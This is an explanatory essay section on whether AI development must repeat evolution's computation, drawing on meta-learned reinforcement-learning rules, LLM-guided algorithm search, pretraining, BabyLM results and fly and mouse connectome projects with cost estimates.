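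A population of a million animals would pass 27,600 lifetimes within one generation. Each animal has to learn for itself, but an engineer can train one network for 1,597 epochs and copy it as often as needed, without training 27,600 new networks on the same facts about canaries.

The search is more worthwhile if the prior helps with many different tasks, because a copy of a trained network has only the skills that network learned. A great deal of computation beforehand may also be justified when experience is scarce, as when a robot must adapt to a damaged leg within minutes. But evolved priors would reduce the total computation needed to build an AGI only if they were general enough to use many times or took little computation to find.

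### What evolution leaves to the learner

A capable learner can also reduce how much evolution builds in. Le (2026) studied this in *Relocating Nonlinearity* using genetic programming, which evolves short formulas by mutating and recombining them. Each formula's output went to a separate learner, such as a random forest (a collection of decision trees), which turned it into an answer. Le trained a new learner for every formula in every generation, so only the formulas were inherited.

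One task was to tell whether the number of −1s among four inputs, each either +1 or −1, was even or odd. Four other inputs were irrelevant. At the start, the best formula was right 71.3% of the time, with or without a random forest. After 100 generations, the best formula was right 100% of the time with the forest but 39.4% of the time without it, which is worse than guessing.

For example, the sum of the four inputs can be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the correct answer alternates between even and odd along that list. The sum by itself is a poor answer, but a learner that can store a separate answer for each sum needs no other input. Without a learner, a formula has to multiply all four inputs together, which evolution rarely discovered. Formulas without a learner solved the task in 2 of 30 runs, and those with a random forest solved it in all 30.

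Le tested 63 combinations of task and method. The gap between innate and learned performance widened in 44 of them. Only four showed evolution taking over what learning had supplied, and three of those had no separate learner.

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, slow learning reduced an organism's offspring, so selection favoured filling in at least some of the open genes. Le's formulas faced no penalty for learning. Real animals fall somewhere in between, because slow learners are more likely to die young, as in Zador's comparison of two species. We would therefore expect genomes to contain mainly what is dangerous or slow to learn.

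This gives some support to the rival view, because evolution would have less to store if the learner were general. But it also suggests a problem for engineers who copy innate circuits from a brain. A circuit that evolved to suit one learner may look useless on its own and may not help a different one.

The learner also doesn't always help. In another of Le's tasks, two inputs selected which of four other inputs to report, and no combination solved it in more than one of 30 runs. The benefit depended on whether the problem could be split into a simple inherited part and a part the learner could handle.

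In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) studied another way to keep the inherited part small. They built networks for memory tasks by copying a module of 20 to 80 neurons and linking each copy to the one before. One task was to report whether the last n digits of a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, for every n up to 40.

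The links between 80-neuron modules contain 38 × 80^2, or about 243,000, connections. Much as Shuvaev and colleagues had done, Hamidi and colleagues trained a small network to generate these connections instead of training them directly. By the dimensions they give, this network would have roughly 3,000 parameters, and that number hardly grew as the tasks became longer. When the modules were small, the generated links also withstood random changes better than directly trained ones.

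A brain made of many similar units could benefit in the same way, since a few rules would serve all of them. But the experiment doesn't show how long evolution would take to find such rules. The small network learned by gradient descent instead of selection, and the researchers designed the modules and the task order.

### A learning rule found by machine

Some experiments search for the learning rule itself. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Nature, 2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced a hand-written rule with a neural network that determines how other networks learn.

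A conventional learning rule specifies what an agent should predict. For example, DQN, the rule behind DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, trains a network to estimate future reward. Each estimate moves towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation. DeepMind's later DiscoRL system also trains its agents to make predictions, but it doesn't fix in advance what some of them mean.

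The search runs in a loop:

1. Many agents play different games and record their actions, rewards and predictions.
2. A shared "meta-network" reads these records and sets targets for each agent's actions and predictions.
3. The agents adjust their own connections to move towards the targets.
4. The researchers measure how well the updated agents play and calculate how changing the meta-network would have improved the result.

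The meta-network starts with random connections, so its output is useless at first. After the search, its connections stay fixed and it can train new agents on new games.

Oh and colleagues trained one learning rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They then added two more collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30, to train Disco103. They tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, none of which had been used in the search. They report that the discovered rules outperformed many human-designed ones and were at least competitive with the best on several difficult benchmarks. The rules improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

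Machines can now find learning rules that compete with those experts write, which is evidence that Byrnes's historical observation is not a permanent rule. But people still chose the agents' general design, the games and the use of gradient descent, so the machine searched for only one part of a learning system.

According to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, the search for Disco103 used 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 60 hours. At a rated speed of about 6 × 10^13 FLOP per second per core, the total is at most

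2,048 × (6 × 10^13) × 216,000 ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

That is about a thirtieth of the computation Cotra estimates for one human lifetime and less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. It is about 170 core-months, which is modest for this kind of work. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that searches for learning algorithms can take thousands of TPU-months and that the results often transfer poorly to new environments.

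The discovered rule still learns slowly by human standards. Gaspard reports that each agent's lifetime during the search lasted between 20 million and 200 million steps. Even if a step is a single frame of an Atari game, 200 million steps is more than a month of continuous play.

Gaspard, an independent researcher, also tested Disco103 on much smaller agents. Some tasks were Atari games from the original search, but the agents read the game's memory instead of its images. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN and with a new rule discovered on 16 artificial games, whose workings and rewards came from random neural networks. The table gives average scores for five agents after 4 million steps. Higher scores are better.

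| Game | Untrained meta-network | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN, an older rule written by people, beat Disco103 on four of the six games. This suggests that a discovered rule's advantage can depend on conditions similar to those of the search that found it. The result doesn't contradict DeepMind's, because DeepMind used larger agents and trained them for much longer, and five agents per game is a small sample.

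Gaspard's own search took about 616 hours of graphics-card time. Its rule beat the untrained meta-network on all 26 games in the study, including the six in the table, so training on random games can improve a learning rule. The rule didn't beat DQN on any of those six. The artificial games gave a reward at every step and ended after 128 steps, which may have provided little practice in planning for distant rewards.

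### Searches guided by language models

Language models offer another way to search for algorithms. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which keeps a population of computer programs and uses a language model to modify some of the better ones. An automatic test then scores the new versions, and the best become the starting point for further changes. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve are similar open-source systems.

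*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to learning rules. Each candidate is a working program with its own loss function, and it may add networks or memory. The agent's main network, the optimizer and the training loop stay the same, so differences in performance come from the rule.

These searches can be cheap. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for algorithms that play many games. One run tested about 6,400 programs and used about 300 million input tokens and 550 million output tokens. At list prices, the language model cost about $5,400, not counting the processors that tested the programs.

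Many runs are far smaller. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 runs of open systems. A typical run produced about 100 programs and called a language model 134 times, using 1.7 million input tokens and 535,000 output tokens. At the prices in the game-playing study, such a run would cost about $7.

At one bit per comparison, 6,400 tests provide at most 800 bytes of information, less than a C++ program of a few hundred lines usually contains. Most of the design must therefore come from the language model and from any code the researchers supplied. The model was trained on a large amount of code and mathematics, so its changes are much more likely to make sense than random mutations. The small number of tests doesn't mean that blind search would find good algorithms easily.

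The $5,400 therefore covers a search that starts from human knowledge, but not the cost of training the model. An engineer doesn't have to pay that cost again for each search, though, because the model is already available for other purposes.

### Scaling up from small tasks

DeepMind's search used at least 3 × 10^18 times less computation than evolution's 10^41 FLOP. Its result shows that engineers can discover something useful about learning without a search on evolution's scale, but not that they can discover everything evolution did with so little computation.

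Midler and Vazquez's experiment gives one way to imagine a larger search. Its 40 million epochs amount to about 25,000 ordinary trainings. If finding a useful prior for a brain-sized learner took 25,000 human lifetimes of computation, the total would be

25,000 × 10^24 = 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP,

or about 50 times the computation used to train Grok 4. That would be expensive, but still about 4 trillion times less than the evolution anchor.

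However, we have little reason to trust that ratio. Random changes are less likely to help when more parts have to work together, so a larger design may need many more candidates. Gradients reduce this problem, but calculating them through an agent's entire learning process takes a lot of memory and computation. Oh and colleagues had to develop special methods to make it practical even for game-playing agents.

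Shorter tests would save computation but can reject learners that would later succeed. After 500,000 steps of Acrobot, agents using Gaspard's rule almost always failed, with an average score of −499. By 4 million steps, four of the five agents had learned to reach the goal. A test that ended at 500,000 steps would have made the rule look useless for this task. This problem could be much worse for abilities that take a child years to develop.

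Games and parity problems also give quick, clear feedback, but no comparable test would show whether a learner will eventually be good at science. Researchers could use many smaller tests, but they would need some assurance that doing well on those tests leads to the ability they want.

Oh and colleagues found that their rule still worked for agents with many more parameters and much more training data than those used to discover it. If this holds more widely, an engineer could search for a rule with small agents and use it to train a large one, without testing every candidate at full size. But neither DeepMind's rule nor Gaspard's has yet come close to learning a new game in minutes, as people do, and we don't know how much computation it would take to find a rule that can.

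## Language-model pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Language models can pick up some new tasks within minutes, although nobody searched for a learning rule that would let them. The ability emerges during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, called this stage "crappy evolution" in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He meant that pretraining is a practical way to prepare a network so that other kinds of training can work, since nobody knows how to rerun evolution.

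At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent that was supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse by trial and error, without starting from a pretrained language model. It received rewards too rarely to learn anything. Developers now build such agents on top of a language model, which has already learned in pretraining what buttons and search boxes are for.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

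Evolution and pretraining both supply priors before a learner begins its task, and many learners can share them. According to Karpathy, pretraining gives a model both knowledge and small circuits that let it learn from its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights.

Training a network to predict text can also teach it to learn from context, because each document has its own names, format and style. A network that picks these up from the first page predicts the second page better, so gradient descent strengthens any circuit that helps it do so. One such circuit is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned a Captain Okonkwo, the induction head makes "Okonkwo" a more likely prediction after the next "Captain", even if the name never appeared in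 training. Pretraining is therefore a form of meta-learning, with gradient descent as the outer process and in-context learning as the inner one.

Unlike pretraining, which passes on finished weights, evolution passes on a compact recipe. Karpathy first said that evolution must encode the weights of a brain in DNA, since a zebra can run within minutes of birth. Patel objected that the genome is too small to specify every synapse, and Karpathy agreed that it must encode learning algorithms as well. In the interview and a later essay, Patel gives the genome's size as three gigabytes, which would allow a byte for each base pair. The correct figure is about 775 megabytes, roughly a quarter of that, which strengthens his objection.

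Evolution also had no human writing to learn from. Karpathy says developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because their models imitate what people have put on the internet. If people wrote DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens at 1,000 words an hour, the writing took 1.2 × 10^14 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP per second, their brains performed about 10^29 FLOP, roughly ten thousand times the computation in the model's main training run. This estimate is very rough, since machines wrote some of the text and a token is often less than a word. It also leaves out the computation the writers' brains performed while they were growing up.

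Evolution selected genomes by how well animals fared after learning, whereas pretraining directly corrects a network's predictions and produces the ability to learn as a by-product. Karpathy suspects that the knowledge models acquire in pretraining gets in the way, because they rely on it where it doesn't apply. He would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

### Whether priors explain the data gap

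Patel returned to the subject in June 2026 in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He argued that evolution can't account for the gap in data because the genome is small and even pretrained models need so much data for each new skill. A critic argued online the same month that most of the gap can be explained. In the critic's view, people start with strong priors and very large brains, and they probably plan with a learned model of the world, so they need much less real experience.

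A genome too small to hold a model's weights could still hold a recipe that makes learning much faster. To see how much such a recipe could help, suppose an ideal learner doesn't know which inherited recipe is best, so it gives equal weight to every recipe that would fit in the functional tenth of the genome, about 6.2 × 10^8 bits. Its surprise at each step is −log2 of the probability it gave to what came next. However much data it sees, its total surprise will exceed that of a learner born with the best recipe by at most 6.2 × 10^8 bits.

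Spread over the 200 million words of a childhood, this comes to as much as 3 bits a word, which would be a severe handicap, but over 33 trillion tokens it is only about 0.00002 bits a token. The information in the genome could therefore make a large difference to a child, but its absence can't by itself explain why a model needs trillions of tokens. A shortage of computation could explain it, because the ideal learner would have to run all 2^620,000,000 recipes at once. Evolution may have helped people more by sparing them the work of finding a good way to learn than by reducing the data they need.

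The critic appeals to priors from childhood as well as evolution. People learned Dubey and colleagues' video game much more slowly without familiar cues, many of which come from experience. The critic also estimates that a twelve-year-old has received about 15 times as much information through the eyes as a frontier text corpus contains. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on Gwern's website, answers that such raw quantities mean little because most of what reaches the eye is predictable. Patel's point about the intelligence of deaf people also applies to language, since deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words.

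Brain size explains less than the critic suggests. The comparison is between 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for one of the largest models, a ratio of 15. Under the scaling law that Patel used, enlarging a network k times, when it has the usual balance of size and data, divides the data it needs by

[1 + (β/α)(1 − k^−α)]^(1/β).

With the original published constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, a network 15 times larger needs about a quarter of the data. Even an infinitely large network needs about a ninth of the data, which is close to Patel's factor of ten.

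This limit applies to networks trained in the usual way. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training enormous networks on small, varied datasets at very high learning rates, in the hope that they will memorize less and generalize more like people. The proposal is speculative, and testing it would take models with trillions of parameters.

The evidence for planning is better, but it comes from games. EfficientZero V2 learned many Atari games in two hours of play, and a later system, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds in Minecraft after training only on about 2,500 hours of recordings. The critic concedes that nobody has built a world model general enough to do the same for everything language models handle. Planning and replay also use extra computation to save data. If they close the gap, human-like sample efficiency will make training more expensive, roughly as the hidden-cost argument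 predicts, though for a different reason.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all the data that self-driving companies use, because the teenager also has years of life experience. But he thinks the brain can do things that no existing algorithm can, even with the same data. One could give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours of driving lessons. He argues that if any existing algorithm could learn to drive this way, somebody would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what self-driving companies do. The critic agrees that some ideas are missing but expects them to resemble known methods, and points out that a car's computer can hold only a small network. That limit may explain why a car drives worse than a person, but it doesn't explain why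 no larger system has learned to drive from a simulated childhood.

### New skills after pretraining

Patel's argument about new skills is harder to answer, because it grants that pretraining may make up for evolution. If it does, a pretrained model and an educated person both have that stage behind them and should learn new skills at similar rates. Patel's evidence that they don't comes largely from the data industry. Companies such as Mercor and Surge recruit specialists to produce examples of very specific tasks, including turning old documents into polished Word files. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model also attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

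This evidence shows what developers pay for, which may be much more than a model needs to become competent. They want reliable performance across whole occupations, and Patel himself points out that they can spread the cost over billions of uses.

In-context learning is the obvious counterexample. A frontier model can read the documentation for an unfamiliar programming tool once and then use it correctly. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites an experiment in which a model learned an unknown language from a book. GPT-6 Astra also completed most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in roughly as many moves as humans take. Patel's own example, an educated person picking up a new programming language, is therefore a poor one for his case, because a model can probably do much of that from a manual.

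What the model learns from a prompt doesn't last, because the prompt doesn't change its weights. Once the prompt is gone, the model has to read the manual again. Karpathy compares the prompt to working memory and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Patel estimated the difference for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Its weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token of training data, while its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for each token in the prompt, a ratio of 35 million. This ratio exaggerates how much more the model learns from a prompt, because picking one token out of 100,000 conveys only about 17 bits. Most of the 320 kilobytes consists of intermediate results calculated from weights the model already had.

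In-context learning is thus an answer to Patel for skills that fit in a prompt and build on what the model already knows, but not for a trade that someone learns over months and keeps. To test this directly, researchers could give models and educated adults the same manual and exercises, count how many exercises each needed, and test them again later without the manual. Neither Patel nor his critic offers such a comparison.

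### What a child's share of text can teach

Language models also need far more text than a child ever hears before they can learn from a prompt. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, entrants train a language model on less text, at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The third challenge also limited them to about ten passes through the data (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

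Some of the entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens, on a grammar test called BLiMP. The test consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical point, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. All the entries fell short of people on GLUE, a broader set of language-understanding tasks. They also scored below 60% on a test of everyday world knowledge, where guessing gives 50%. Another group found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at following the unspoken rules of conversation.

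The table gives average scores on the language tasks. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, an older standard design | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winning entry in 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million, so a better design more than made up for having a tenth of the data. People found that design without anything like an evolutionary search, which supports the rival view. But progress isn't steady, since no new entry beat GPT-BERT in the larger track. The entrants' most popular idea was to order the training text by difficulty, which is the nearest thing to a developmental schedule, but it brought no consistent benefit.

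Design matters so much here because there is little data to correct a bad one. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) makes this point as a criticism, because a model whose behaviour comes mainly from its built-in biases provides little evidence about people unless they share those biases. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced the fourth challenge in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. It adds Dutch and Chinese and could show whether designs developed on English suit other languages.

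Even these results flatter the machines in some ways. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, find that models trained on child-like corpora generally remain below human level on tests of syntax. They object that a child hears each sentence once and that the training text contains little speech addressed to children. In the original 2024 version of GPT-BERT, such speech made up about a tenth of the data. Another third came from Cosmopedia, a collection that a larger language model had written. (The scores in the table come from versions retrained on the standard BabyLM text.)

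In another respect the comparison disadvantages machines, because entrants used very little computation. The rules limit words but not FLOP, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes. The larger GPT-BERT has 120 million parameters and processed about 1.6 billion tokens, which took roughly 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's estimate for a human upbringing. Within the range that entrants tried, more computation didn't clearly raise scores in the two text-only tracks, so matching a child's computation would help only with a method that could make use of the extra FLOP.

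The organizers had hoped to test the models with prompts alone, but found that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which induction heads formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is at least 12 times the number of words Patel estimates for a childhood, so the quantity of language children hear can't explain their ability to learn from a few examples.

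### Priors from patterns on a grid

Networks can also get some of this ability without language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) added a short stage before ordinary pretraining, in which a transformer learned to predict patterns on a 12-by-12 grid of squares, each in one of ten states. For each sequence, a new tiny neural network with random, fixed weights determined every square's next state from the three-by-three block around it. To predict the next grid, the transformer had to work out the rule from the earlier ones. Lee and colleagues discarded sequences that a file-compression program could shrink too much, because these were too regular.

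After 164 million tokens of these patterns, the models trained on ordinary text, mathematics or code. They were 1.3 to 1.6 times faster to reach the final performance of models that had skipped the patterns, and they ended with 4–6% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, needed about 61 billion tokens to get as far as a model that had skipped them got with 98 billion, a saving of more than 200 tokens of text for each token of grid patterns.

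The evolved networks in Midler and Vazquez's experiment would have needed thousands of lifetimes to make up for the search that produced them. Here the extra stage added less than 0.2% to the training data and saved many times more than it used in a single run. This doesn't count the researchers' trials with different kinds of patterns. The kind of pattern mattered, since text benefited most from complex patterns and code from simpler ones.

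An early stage of training on grid patterns also worked better than a similar stage on ordinary web text, even when the text was ten times longer. Lee and colleagues suggest that a network starting on text spends its early training on superficial regularities, such as which words tend to occur together. The grids lack these shortcuts. The benefit lay mostly in the attention layers, which let a transformer relate one part of its input to another. Resetting those layers before the text stage hurt performance most, while keeping some of the others made performance on web text worse.

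Lee and colleagues tested whether the early stage had merely put the weights in a convenient range, as reviewers suspected of Midler and Vazquez's result. The grid-trained models did better than a control that imitated simple statistics of trained weights. They also had 22 times as many attention heads that behave like part of an induction head as randomly initialized models. Training on invented patterns, in an amount that a frontier training run would process in a few minutes, had started to build the circuitry that BabyLM models lack. Nobody has yet shown that this would let a model learn language from the number of words a child encounters.

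The experiment weakens the argument that a small genome implies modest priors. The program that generates the patterns is short, but training on its output changes billions of weights in useful ways. A genome could also encode a compact process that generates training data, and the waves of activity that cross a chick's retina before it hatches may be an example. Engineers can write such a program without copying anything evolution found.

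This 1.6-fold gain is small, though, compared with the gap it would have to close, which is a factor of thousands. Improvements on reasoning tests were also mostly modest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Lee and colleagues tested no model larger than 3 billion parameters, and with some kinds of pattern, adding more eventually stopped increasing the benefit.

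### Paying, avoiding or borrowing

Pretraining mostly reuses what people have already learned. The text contains concepts, explanations and methods that human brains worked out, and those brains depended on evolution and on centuries of culture. A developer gets the results by collecting the text and training on it, without repeating evolution's computation. DeepSeek's 10^25 FLOP is about 1/10^16 of Cotra's estimate for evolution.

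Some of the search may be avoidable. Lee and colleagues' models gained their circuits from random grids, without any human writing, and GPT-BERT's advantage came from a design that people worked out in a few years. These are the kind of general, compact priors that supporters of the rival view expect, but so far they account for only a small part of human efficiency.

Pretrained models still learn less efficiently than the brain, and the hidden-cost argument is about that efficiency. But pretraining has shown that developers can build very capable systems without it, provided that people have already recorded what the systems need to know. Where they haven't, the brain's advantage is still plain. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't taught AI systems to do complex, open-ended work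 with one.

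## Mapping fly and mouse brains to copy what evolution built

Where human writing doesn't supply the brain's priors, engineers could try to copy them from brains. Michael Andregg, who runs the San Francisco company Eon Systems, wants to reverse-engineer the algorithms that evolution produced in "the most expensive training run in history", according to RoboHorizon's *EON Uploaded a Fruit Fly's Brain, and It Actually Works* (2026). Engineers would then have to measure and interpret a brain, but they wouldn't have to repeat evolution's search, however long it took.

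Engineers could copy a brain's wiring, the genetic program that grows the wiring, or only particular circuits, such as those that compute reward. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, and it records the wiring of one animal, usually an adult. The genetic program is much shorter and closer to what evolution passes on.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Synapses | State of the map |
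|---|---|---|---|
| The worm C. elegans | 302 | about 10^4 | Complete since 1986 |
| Fruit-fly larva, brain | 3,000 | 5 × 10^5 | Complete |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | 5.45 × 10^7 | Complete in 2024 |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | over 166,000 | over 10^8 | Complete in 2026 |
| Mouse, brain | 70 million | roughly 10^11 | A cubic millimetre |
| Human, brain | 86 billion | roughly 10^14 | A cubic millimetre |

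### The fly connectome

To map a brain, researchers cut it into thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the first such map of a whole adult fly brain, known as FlyWire. FlyWire used 21 million images from Davi Bock's laboratory, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

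Checking took about 33 person-years. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that the project involved 287 researchers and more than 76 laboratories, as well as public volunteers. The map still has gaps. The software found about 130 million synapses, but it could attach only 45% of the receiving ends to a neuron that someone had checked. To avoid false connections, Dorkenwald and colleagues counted two neurons as connected only if they shared at least five synapses, which left 2.7 million connections.

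In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The project took about ten years, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей*, 2026).

The fly is a poor test of how compact the rules for wiring a brain can be. Identifying one of its 139,255 neurons takes about 17 bits, so listing its 2.7 million connections would take about 46 million bits. The fly's genome has about 180 million base pairs, or 360 million bits, enough to store that list several times over.

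### Predicting activity from wiring

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) models the fly's motion-detecting circuits using 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The researchers took the number of synapses in each connection from connectomes and used data on gene activity to determine which connections excite and which inhibit.

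The researchers didn't know each neuron's response speed, its resting voltage or the strength of its synapses. They assumed that all neurons of one type are alike and that the same wiring repeats across the eye, which reduced the unknowns to 734 numbers. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate more than a million. They set the 734 numbers by training the network to estimate motion in film clips, without using any recordings from fly neurons.

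Some cells in the fly's visual system respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The median prediction from a set of trained networks was right for all 32 cell types whose preference experimenters had established. The networks also correctly identified the fly's known motion detectors, the T4 and T5 cells. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the 734 numbers set by training still did well on brightness but did badly on the direction of motion, so predicting direction well depended on training on the task as well as on the wiring.

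But the task alone would not have been enough to find the fly's mechanism. In real flies, one type of motion detector responds to upward movement. In some of the 50 networks Lappalainen and colleagues trained, this detector also preferred upward movement, while in others it preferred downward movement or had no preference. The groups' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. An engineer who only wanted to detect motion could use any of these networks, which suggests that copying evolution's exact solution is sometimes unnecessary.

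Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons without any training. Each neuron has a voltage v that changes according to

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,

where V_rest is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds, and g is input from other neurons, which fades over about 5 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, it changes g in each of its targets by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, upward if the neuron excites and downward if it inhibits. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. With these values, a resting neuron would need simultaneous input through about 160 excitatory synapses to fire. The 0.275 was the only number the researchers were free to adjust.

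When the researchers strongly activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's mouthparts fired in every simulation, but it fired in one simulation out of 100 after they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction to salt, would discourage feeding. Activating those neurons with light in living flies did discourage feeding.

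Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of their model's 164 testable predictions were right. That figure is flattering, because 106 of the tests asked whether activating a type of cell would make a fly extend its mouthparts, and only 14 types did. The model got 101 of those tests right, but answering "no" every time would have got 92 right. On the remaining tests, its accuracy was 84%. Futurism reported the model's accuracy as 95%, which matches its score on the mouthpart tests alone.

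Every neuron in the model is silent until excited, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, and the model missed a cell type that seems to work by releasing others from inhibition. It also missed one that appears to act through neuropeptides, chemical signals that can spread beyond a single synapse. Once built, neither this model nor the motion model changes its connections with experience. Both are good evidence that wiring helps explain what a finished circuit does, but they don't show how a brain learns efficiently.

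### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, a co-founder of Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. According to the brain-emulation organization Carboncopies, Andregg seemingly confirmed online that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts drew millions of views. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) then presented uploading as a way for people to keep up with superintelligence.

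Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) made a much more modest claim. The team, which included Shiu, had connected his brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, virtual tastes and dust activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The program then reads the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain, and uses it to control speed, turning, cleaning and feeding. Other programs, trained to imitate how real flies walk, turn the walking commands into leg movements.

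The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. They called the visual model's output "decorative" because it had little effect on the fly's behaviour. The simulation largely lacked learning, hunger and other internal states. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that neuroscientists also asked how the brain could control the body without a modelled nerve cord, and whether the simulated brain showed the activity pattern real flies use to track their heading.

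Researchers at the University of Washington answered the claim with a parody. In *The digital sphinx*, they attached a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body, trained artificial networks to connect the two, and got the fly to walk. They suggested that a randomly connected network might have worked as well as the worm's. Reviewers for the journal eLife asked them to test this, because the worm's brain also produces rhythms, which might have helped.

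The leg movements of Eon's fly came from imitation learning, not from a connectome, so its lifelike walking is poor evidence for the brain model behind it. The best support for that model is still the feeding and grooming experiments from 2024.

### The cost of a mouse and a human brain

Mammals matter more to the hidden-cost argument because they have a cortex. In April 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. The whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than the mapped piece.

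In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the figures as $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years and produce 500 petabytes of images, and the whole project could take 17 years. Checking is so expensive because the work grows with the volume of tissue. At the fly's rate of checking per cubic millimetre, checking the mouse brain would take over 900,000 person-years.

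Asimov Press now considers $100 million and five years feasible, because of three advances:

- Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells to 20 times its original size, so that ordinary light microscopes, which are faster than electron microscopes, can resolve the neurons.
- E11 Bio, a nonprofit that Marblestone's Convergent Research helped to launch, makes each neuron produce its own mixture of marker proteins. If software loses track of a fibre, it can look for the same mixture further on. Twenty proteins, each present or absent, allow about a million mixtures.
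- PATHFINDER, a program from Google, speeds up checking to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour.

The estimate may be optimistic. At PATHFINDER's rate, checking the map of a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. If people did all of that work at $20 an hour, checking alone would cost about $150 million, though the barcodes should reduce the amount of checking. The price is also a projection, since nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

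Even if mapping a mouse brain cost only $100 million, mapping a human brain would be unaffordable. The human brain has 1,200 times as many neurons and about 3,000 times the volume, so mapping it would cost roughly $120 billion to $300 billion. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors without such a map, but they had to guess the connections from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells.

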